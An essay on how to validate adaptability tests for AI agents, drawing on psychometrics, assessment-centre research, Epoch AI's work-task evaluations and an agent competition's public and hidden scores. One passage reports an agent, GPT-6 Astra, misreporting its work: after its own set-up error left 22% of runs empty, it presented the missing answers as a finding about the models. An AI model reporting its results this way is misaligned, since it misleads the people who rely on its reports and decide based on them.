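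The agreement between MicroDYN and the Genetics Lab is also less impressive than it looks. In *Sometimes Less Is Not Enough*, a commentary on a later study of the same three tests, Kretzschmar points out that both use the same kind of equations, have similar interfaces and reward the same strategy of varying one input at a time. A student who knows this strategy will do well on both. MicroFIN would be a better check because it works differently, but it had only two tasks. Greiff and his co-authors agree in their reply, *Sometimes More is Too Much*, that this was a shortcoming.

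Fischer also reports how MicroDYN relates to written problems from the international PISA tests of school students, which supply all the necessary information at the start, so students don't need to explore. MicroDYN correlated with these problems at 0.73 to 0.77, about as closely as with the Genetics Lab. The figures come from different analyses, so the comparison is rough, but it casts doubt on whether MicroDYN measures a separate ability to learn by exploring. Comparing MicroDYN only with the reasoning test would not have revealed this problem.

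Funke, Fischer and Holt (2017), in *When Less Is Less*, argue that short systems like these are useful for studying specific skills but have limited value as measures of complex problem solving as a whole. Schoppek and Fischer (2015), in *Complex problem solving*, describe MicroDYN as reliable but say its validity is controversial. The long simulations were closer to real management problems, but they were unreliable and agreed poorly with one another. The short ones solved much of that problem by making the tasks simpler and more alike. A developer of agent tests could easily make the same compromise by generating several tests from one template. Those tests would correlate highly but measure a narrower ability than the name "adaptability" suggests.

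### A network of predictions

Pairwise correlations are only part of a nomological network. A theory of adaptability should also predict how performance changes over time and which people adapt best. Lang and Bliese (2009), in *General Mental Ability and Two Types of Adaptation to Unforeseen Change*, made such predictions easier to test by separating four aspects of performance on a task that changes:

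- basal performance, the general level of performance on the task
- skill acquisition, how fast the person improves before the change
- transition adaptation, how well the person avoids an immediate loss when the change occurs
- reacquisition adaptation, how well the person relearns the task afterwards

They fit a separate curve to each person's performance. The immediate loss is the difference between the person's performance after the change and the level the earlier curve predicts. Stasielowicz used the same method for the share task.

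In *Adaptation of teams in response to unforeseen change*, 64 teams of three made a series of decisions over three hours, and halfway through, one of their communication channels began to deteriorate. Meta-analyses have examined how adaptive performance relates to cognitive ability and to goal orientation (the motivation to learn and to perform well). The table compares the findings with what we would expect if these tests measured adaptability.

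| Prediction | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Practice improves performance, an unannounced change lowers it, and further practice restores it | Share task | Held |
| People with higher cognitive ability show better adaptive performance | Meta-analysis of individuals | Held on average, but the strength depends on the method |
| Teams with higher cognitive ability adapt better | 64 teams | Held |
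| People with higher cognitive ability lose less just after a change | Lang and Bliese | Failed: they lost more |
| People with higher cognitive ability relearn faster | Lang and Bliese | No evidence of a relation |
| More motivated people adapt better | Meta-analysis of goal orientation | Held for self-ratings but not for tasks |

The last row is a reason for caution about self-ratings. Self-ratings and tasks relate differently to motivation, but they should relate to it similarly if they measure the same trait. Stasielowicz found the same pattern with how many opportunities people see in their working future, which correlated at 0.26 with self-rated adaptability on tasks but at only −0.05 with errors after the change. People who are optimistic about their careers may describe themselves more favourably.

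The positive average for cognitive ability is also less informative than it seems, because many studies do not separate the immediate loss from relearning. Someone who performs better than others both before and after a change will appear to have adapted better if researchers use only the later scores. The meta-analysis's published data, the *stasielowicz2020 dataset* (2022), have 133 rows and a column for how each study measured adaptation, so other researchers can at least compare the methods.

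### Explaining a failed prediction

The finding that people with higher cognitive ability lost more after a change is surprising. Cronbach and Meehl described three possible reasons for a failed prediction, and all three are plausible here.

This result may come from how the test is scored. People who score higher before a change have more room to drop, so a loss score can make them look less adaptable even when they still perform better afterwards. AGNI's adaptation gap has the same problem. If this explains the result, the relation with ability should weaken or reverse when researchers compare people who performed equally well before the change.

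The theory may be wrong instead. Able people may learn the original task so thoroughly that they rely more on its particular rules, and their performance would then drop more when the task changes. Researchers could test this by recording the strategies people use before the change. If performance drops most among those who rely most on the old rules, the score may be valid, and researchers would have to drop the assumption that ability always helps.

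Or the experiment may have created conditions in which ability could not help. *General Mental Ability and Goal Type* (Howe, 2019) suggests that able people may "choke", performing worse than expected, depending on the kind of goal they pursue. It also suggests that the relation between ability and performance may change as people gain experience with unexpected changes. An experiment that varies the goals and includes several changes can test both ideas.

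These explanations are useful because they lead to different experiments. Without such experiments, a researcher could defend any favoured test by blaming the theory or the set-up whenever a prediction failed. It helps to write down in advance which result would count against the test.

### Must the trait cause the scores?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, object to basing validity on a network. In their view, a test is valid for measuring a trait only if the trait exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations with other tests do not establish either condition.

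In Zhu's leaderboard data, release date accounted for about half of the variance in AI models' general capability. Release date would therefore probably correlate well with many adaptability tests, and it would have several of the other relations that a theory of adaptability predicts. But a model's adaptability does not determine its release date, so the date does not measure adaptability.

Defenders of the network can reply that it can include experiments as well as correlations. Researchers can change something that should affect adaptation and see whether the scores change. Stasielowicz (2024), in *The importance of change communication and state motivation when adapting to changes*, did this with 300 people and another bank task. One group received no information about a change. A second was told at the start that the requirements might change. A third received the same early hint and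 was told, right after the change, that the importance of the cues had changed.

The two hints together reduced the immediate loss, and most of the benefit lasted through the later stages. The early hint alone did not help much. These results fit a theory that people first have to notice that their routine no longer works. They also resemble the AGNI result, where announcing a change recovered most of the adaptation gap. In an earlier experiment, Bröder and Schiffer gave participants a vaguer hint after a change, telling them that the stock market was now in a different country and that the two environments could differ. This hint had little effect on participants' strategies, so a hint's content seems to matter as well as its timing.

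The experiment only partly answers Borsboom and his co-authors. It shows that scores respond to information about a change, but a hint alters the situation, not the person's adaptability, and it reveals part of the answer. Even if a hint helps everyone, that does not explain why some people lose more than others without it, which is the difference an adaptability test is supposed to measure. A better experiment would improve adaptability while leaving other skills alone, then check whether only the adaptability scores rise. This is difficult with people, but training on hidden changes makes it possible with agents.

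Borsboom and his co-authors have the better definition of validity, since a tester who claims that an agent scored well because it is adaptable is making a causal claim. The network is still a reasonable way to collect evidence for that claim, as long as experiments count for more than correlations.

### What carries over to AI agents

Several of Pulakos's eight kinds of adaptability have clear counterparts in agents, including learning new tools, coping with uncertainty and solving problems creatively. Handling work stress has no clear counterpart, and physical demands matter only for robots. The full list is still useful because it shows how narrow most agent tests are. An agent that copes well with a read-only folder may cope badly when a user's wishes change.

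Self-ratings are the method least worth copying, because they agreed poorly with performance even in people, who have years of experience of their own behaviour to draw on. The conclusion that complex problem solving differs from reasoning may not apply to AI models, because it depends on how abilities vary among people, and abilities may vary differently among models.

The relation between ability and adaptability can even differ in direction between tests. In Lang and Bliese's experiment, people with higher cognitive ability lost more after the change, but in AGNI, models with higher base scores tended to have smaller gaps. This may be because people build up a routine during an experiment, and the fastest learners may have the most developed routine by the time the task changes. An AGNI agent starts each task afresh, and its habits come from training.

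Measuring immediate loss and relearning separately would be very useful for agents, and it is easier with them than with people. Researchers have to estimate how well a person would have done without the change, because nobody can take the same test twice without remembering the first time. An agent can be restarted from the same saved state. For example, an agent that keeps its notes between tasks could work through ten similar tasks, with a tool changing after the fifth, while a copy did the same tasks with no change. The gap between their scores on the sixth task would show the immediate loss, and how quickly the gap shrank over the last four would show relearning. Repeating both versions many times would separate these effects from chance.

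## Cases in which agreement could be compared with outcomes

Suppose a developer knows how well adaptability test A predicts real results, but has no such record for test B. The two tests agree, so some of the evidence for A should carry over to B. The amount depends on two correlations: r_AB, between the tests, and r_AY, between test A and the outcome. Test B's correlation with the outcome must lie in the range

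r_AB × r_AY ± √((1 − r_AB²) × (1 − r_AY²))

If tests A and B correlate at 0.80 and A correlates at 0.50 with the outcome, B's correlation with the outcome can be anything from about −0.12 to 0.92. The middle of that range is 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, and the range extends about 0.52 on either side, which is the square root of (1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.50²).

The range is this wide because a test can predict an outcome through the part of its scores that the other test doesn't share. Test A shares 64% of its variance with B (0.80 squared) and 25% with the outcome (0.50 squared). The remaining 36% of A's variance is more than enough to account for A's entire correlation with the outcome, so B could have no correlation with the outcome. If the part of B's scores unrelated to A is also unrelated to the outcome, B's correlation with the outcome is 0.40.

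| Agreement between A and B | A's correlation with the outcome | Lowest possible for B | Highest possible for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.39 | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.12 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

These limits also require the developer to know both correlations exactly. With only ten agents, the uncertainty in A's correlation (−0.19 to 0.86, calculated earlier) widens B's range to between −0.74 and 1.00.

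Agreement sets no such limit when neither test has outcome data. Two tests that correlate at 0.80 could both predict the outcome well, or both be unrelated to it. Adaptability tests for agents lack outcome data, and Zhu's predictions of held-out benchmarks don't help because they used no outside outcome. Three cases from other areas come closer to comparing agreement with outcomes.

### Job candidates in assessment centres

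Employers have the outcome records that developers of agents lack. In an assessment centre, job candidates do several exercises, such as a group discussion or a role play with an angry customer. Assessors rate the candidates on traits such as planning and persuasiveness, which psychologists call dimensions. The ratings fit Campbell and Fiske's matrix, with dimensions as traits and exercises as methods.

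*An investigation into assessment centre validity, fairness, and selection drivers* (Petrides, Weinstein and colleagues, 2010) studied a centre that a distribution company in Britain used for junior managers. Assessors rated 487 people on nine dimensions, each in six exercises, and the exercises strongly affected the ratings. Sackett and Dreher had reported the same problem in 1982. Ratings of one dimension in different exercises correlate weakly, while ratings of different dimensions in one exercise correlate highly. This pattern fails Campbell and Fiske's third requirement. For example, a candidate's planning score in the group discussion may be closer to their persuasiveness score in that discussion than to their planning score in the role play.

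Yet assessment centres predict how people do at work. Gaugler, Rosenthal and colleagues (1987), in *Meta-Analysis of Assessment Center Validity*, combined 107 correlations from 50 studies and found an average of 0.37 after statistical corrections. The corrected values had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so some centres predicted much better than others. Arthur, Day and colleagues (2003) added evidence that ratings of separate dimensions also predict performance. Meriac and colleagues (2008), in *Further Evidence for the Validity of Assessment Center Dimensions*, found that seven broad dimensions explained a sizeable part of job performance that cognitive ability and personality did not.

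Part of the puzzle disappears once we see that the two lines of research use different scores. Meriac and colleagues point out that a multitrait-multimethod matrix needs a separate rating for each dimension in each exercise. Employers usually decide on the basis of ratings that combine all the exercises. If k ratings each correlate at v with job performance and at r with one another, their average correlates with job performance at

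k × v / √(k + k × (k − 1) × r)

Suppose six ratings of planning each correlate at 0.20 with performance and at 0.25 with one another. Their average correlates with performance at 0.33. If the ratings agreed more closely, correlating at 0.70 with one another but still at 0.20 with performance, their average would correlate with performance at only 0.23. Averaging helps more in the first case because ratings that agree less can each add useful information that the others lack.

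### Why the ratings cluster by exercise

Researchers have examined assessor error more often than any other explanation. An assessor who likes a candidate's confident opening in the group discussion may give the candidate higher ratings on every dimension in that exercise. If assessor error is the cause, better training and fewer dimensions might fix the problem.

Woehr and Arthur (2003) blamed the design of the centres and of the studies, according to the outline of their review in *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*. When assessors rated each dimension across all the exercises, instead of within each one, ratings of the same dimension agreed more and ratings of different dimensions agreed less. They therefore doubted that there was a paradox. This is encouraging, but some of the extra agreement could come from assessors smoothing out real differences when they rate everything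 together.

Lance (2008), in *Why Assessment Centers Do Not Work the Way They Are Supposed To*, argued that assessment centre ratings vary between exercises because people's behaviour does. Someone may be persuasive in front of a group but hesitant with one angry customer, and an accurate assessor should then give that person two different scores. On this view, the differences between exercises are not just method variance, and a centre that forced the scores to agree would measure behaviour less accurately.

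Lance also recommended that centres stop trying to measure dimensions. Almost all the published replies rejected the argument that dimensions had failed, but a more recent article, *Assessment centers do not measure competencies*, treats the failure as beyond reasonable doubt. Some researchers take a middle position. In *Exercises and Dimensions are the Currency of Assessment Centers*, Hoffman and colleagues found evidence for broad dimensions, exercises and a general factor in four samples. *Conceptual and Empirical Review of the Structure of Assessment Center Dimensions* found support for three broad dimensions: administrative skills, relational skills and drive. Drive and administrative skills were related to mental ability and personality as expected, but the expected relations held less well for relational skills.

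Lance's account explains both the weak agreement and the successful prediction. If the exercises resemble different parts of the job, real differences between them should help predict performance. Assessor error would also explain the weak agreement, but on its own it should make prediction worse. But successful prediction does not show that a centre measures planning or persuasiveness, because a realistic role play could predict how someone treats customers even if every label on the rating form were wrong.

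Agents may vary by situation in the same way. If that is why two adaptability tests disagree, the developer should choose test situations that resemble the planned deployment rather than rely on an average across all situations. Grading error is easier to rule out with agents than with people. A tester can save every attempt and give it to several graders, who each score one trait without seeing the other scores. If the scores still cluster by task, the graders' overall impressions cannot be the cause.

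### A tie on benchmarks and a gap at work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch also tests models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index, but on the work tasks Fable averaged about 82% and Astra 65%.

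Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round of the test, in which six models were given 11 tasks in October, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that each task has a list of requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work, and that the score is the share of them the model meets. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

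In the October round, the previous pair of models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both averaged 65% on the work tasks. Lee gives their index scores as 166 and 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The next pair was also nearly tied on the index, but their scores on the work tasks differed by 17 points.

This is too little to show that the index fails to predict work. Suppose work scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across models and correlate at 0.90 with the index. The work scores of two models with identical index scores would then differ by 17 points or more about one time in six. A small number of tasks would also make the gap uncertain. If the November round had 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 0 to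 34 points.

Models with tied index scores can also differ in ways that matter for particular work. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics part of the index but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. An employer that mostly needs software would weight those results differently from one that needs proofs.

Another test of realistic work favours the other model. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, although it found the model weak at software engineering. A developer's choice of model would therefore depend on which of these two work tests they treated as the outcome.

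### Whether graded work is an outcome

Epoch's test is closer to a real-world outcome than a benchmark is. Its tasks come from real jobs, and its graders apply the standard they would use to accept or reject a colleague's work. The graders can notice a misleading conclusion that an automatic checker would miss.

This is still a test, though, so the score records how good a piece of work looks to its graders, not what happens when someone relies on it. Requirements also differ in difficulty, so a score of 65% doesn't necessarily mean that 65% of the work is done. Hong and colleagues note, for example, that models can suggest promising research directions but struggle with the harder job of designing experiments that someone could carry out. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, which introduced the method, describes it as a subjective evaluation on realistic tasks.

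The setting is also simpler than a job. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* warns that tasks in several work-based benchmarks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores would not mean AI could do whole jobs. Epoch's own tasks require models to gather more context, but someone still has to choose each task and write its requirements in advance.

Epoch removed one task, basic chart-making, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Counting the charts that staff later have to correct would provide a record of real-world outcomes. Removing tasks that models have mastered also changes the average, so scores from different rounds are not on the same scale.

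One error in the October round closely fits the definition of a failure to adapt, although none of this work was designed to measure adaptability. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. The agent had evidence that its set-up was wrong and did not revise its plan. If graders recorded every such obstacle and whether the agent dealt with it, the same work could supply outcome data for an adaptability test.

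### Public and hidden scores in an agent competition

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should rank agents by how well their positions carry over to new tasks. Its most striking evidence is a correlation of −0.13 between public and hidden rankings on one track of a 149-team competition. The figure is correct, but it covers only 13 teams.

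*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) is the original analysis of a competition on agents that help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. All teams had to use the same model, Llama-3-70B. They changed the prompts that produce a plan on the planning track, and the code that carries out a fixed plan on the execution track. Teams received scores on 11 public scenarios during development, and the organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden ones.

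| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
| Different public scores among them | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Average hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

An appendix gives 0.62 for planning, probably because it covers only the 11 teams ranked on both tracks. For execution, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* gives a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.45 and calls the result "suggestive only". That description is fair, because the interval includes a fairly strong negative relation, no relation and a moderate positive one.

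Overfitting explains the drop in planning scores better than it explains the missing correlation in execution. It was an obvious possibility because teams could submit many times and received detailed feedback after each attempt, though they never saw the questions. The organisers then selected each team's best public score, which favours lucky entries as well as good ones. Overfitting should make hidden scores lower than public ones, but the average fell by only 1.40 points on the execution track. It fell by 11.30 on the planning track, where the rankings agreed much better. Overfitting could still have contributed to the missing correlation if the hidden execution scenarios happened to be easier.

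A narrow spread of scores is a better explanation. An agent either passes or fails each scenario, and each is worth about 9 points. If an agent has a 55% chance of passing each one, luck alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 15 points. The 13 execution teams had only five different public scores. If those scores were one scenario apart, the table covered about 36 points, and luck could reorder most of it. The public leader lost three scenarios in the hidden round, falling from 72.73 to 45.45. Two lower-ranked teams each gained two, rising from 45.45 to 63.64.

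The real differences between teams were probably small too. They shared a model and a plan, and Patel and colleagues found that the execution code fell into three tight clusters. The strongest entries mostly added safeguards that caught bad outputs, rather than new designs. If the public and hidden scores measured exactly the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.30, their expected correlation would be 0.30, and 13 teams would produce a correlation of −0.13 or lower about 8% of the time. The result is somewhat surprising even under these assumptions, but it could occur without the two sets of scenarios rewarding different abilities.

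The content of the hidden scenarios supports the same conclusion. The published list shows that many are close variants of public scenarios, although Patel and colleagues describe them as coming from unseen classes of equipment. For example, a public question about a machine's work orders for 2017 has a hidden counterpart about the same machine's corrective work orders for that year. Two tests this similar should rank teams alike if their scores are repeatable. For comparison, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites an analysis of six quite different agent benchmarks, whose rankings correlated at 0.32 to 0.85.

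The hidden score comes from the same benchmark and the same kind of grading, so it is not an outcome. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* acknowledges that it has no data linking rankings to results in deployed systems. It names some results that would count, including how often operators override an agent, how many incidents the agent prevents and how many false alarms it raises.

### Telling three failures apart

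When tests and outcomes don't line up, the developer needs to know where the fault lies, because the remedies differ.

| Failure | Agreement between tests | Relation to the outcome | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests agree but do not predict | High | Weak, although the outcome record is repeatable | Build a test with a different method, closer to the deployment |
| The tests disagree but predict | Low | Useful, especially when combined | Keep the tests, but stop treating them as measures of one trait |
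| The outcome measure is poor | High or low | Weak, or strong for the wrong reason | Improve the outcome record before judging the tests |

Tests can agree without predicting real-world outcomes if their agreement comes from a shared harness or scoring rule that the deployed system lacks. None of the three cases establishes that this happened. Epoch's index comes closest, but the evidence covers only one pair of models on a small number of tasks.

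Assessment centres are the clearest example of measures that disagree with one another but still predict performance. An employer who dropped every exercise that disagreed with the others would lose information about how candidates will perform. A developer can check whether a second adaptability test adds information by predicting the outcome from the first test alone, then from both. If using both improves predictions for agents left out of the fitting, the second test is worth keeping even if the two barely correlate.

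The execution track of the competition is an example of the last failure, because its hidden score was too coarse to serve as a standard. A poor outcome measure can also make a test look better than it is. Gaugler and colleagues found higher correlations when the outcome was a rating of someone's potential. Such a rating is an opinion about the future, much like the assessors' own, so the correlation may be higher partly because two groups of people were making the same kind of judgement.

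Unreliable outcome measures lower the observed correlation between tests and outcomes, by the same formula Spearman used for tests. Suppose an adaptability test has a reliability of 0.90, and its true scores correlate at 0.60 with agents' true rates of recovery from obstacles in deployment. If the recovery log has a reliability of 0.25, the observed correlation will be only about 0.28. With a reliability of 0.75, it will be about 0.49.

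The developer can estimate how reliable the log is by splitting it into odd and even weeks and checking whether the same agents do well in both. This gives a somewhat low estimate because each half is shorter than the full log. Reliability depends most on the number of recorded obstacles. If agents recover from about 60% of obstacles on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, eight obstacles per agent give a reliability of about 0.25. Reaching 0.75 takes about 72 obstacles per agent, and the obstacles have to be similar enough across agents for the comparison to be fair.
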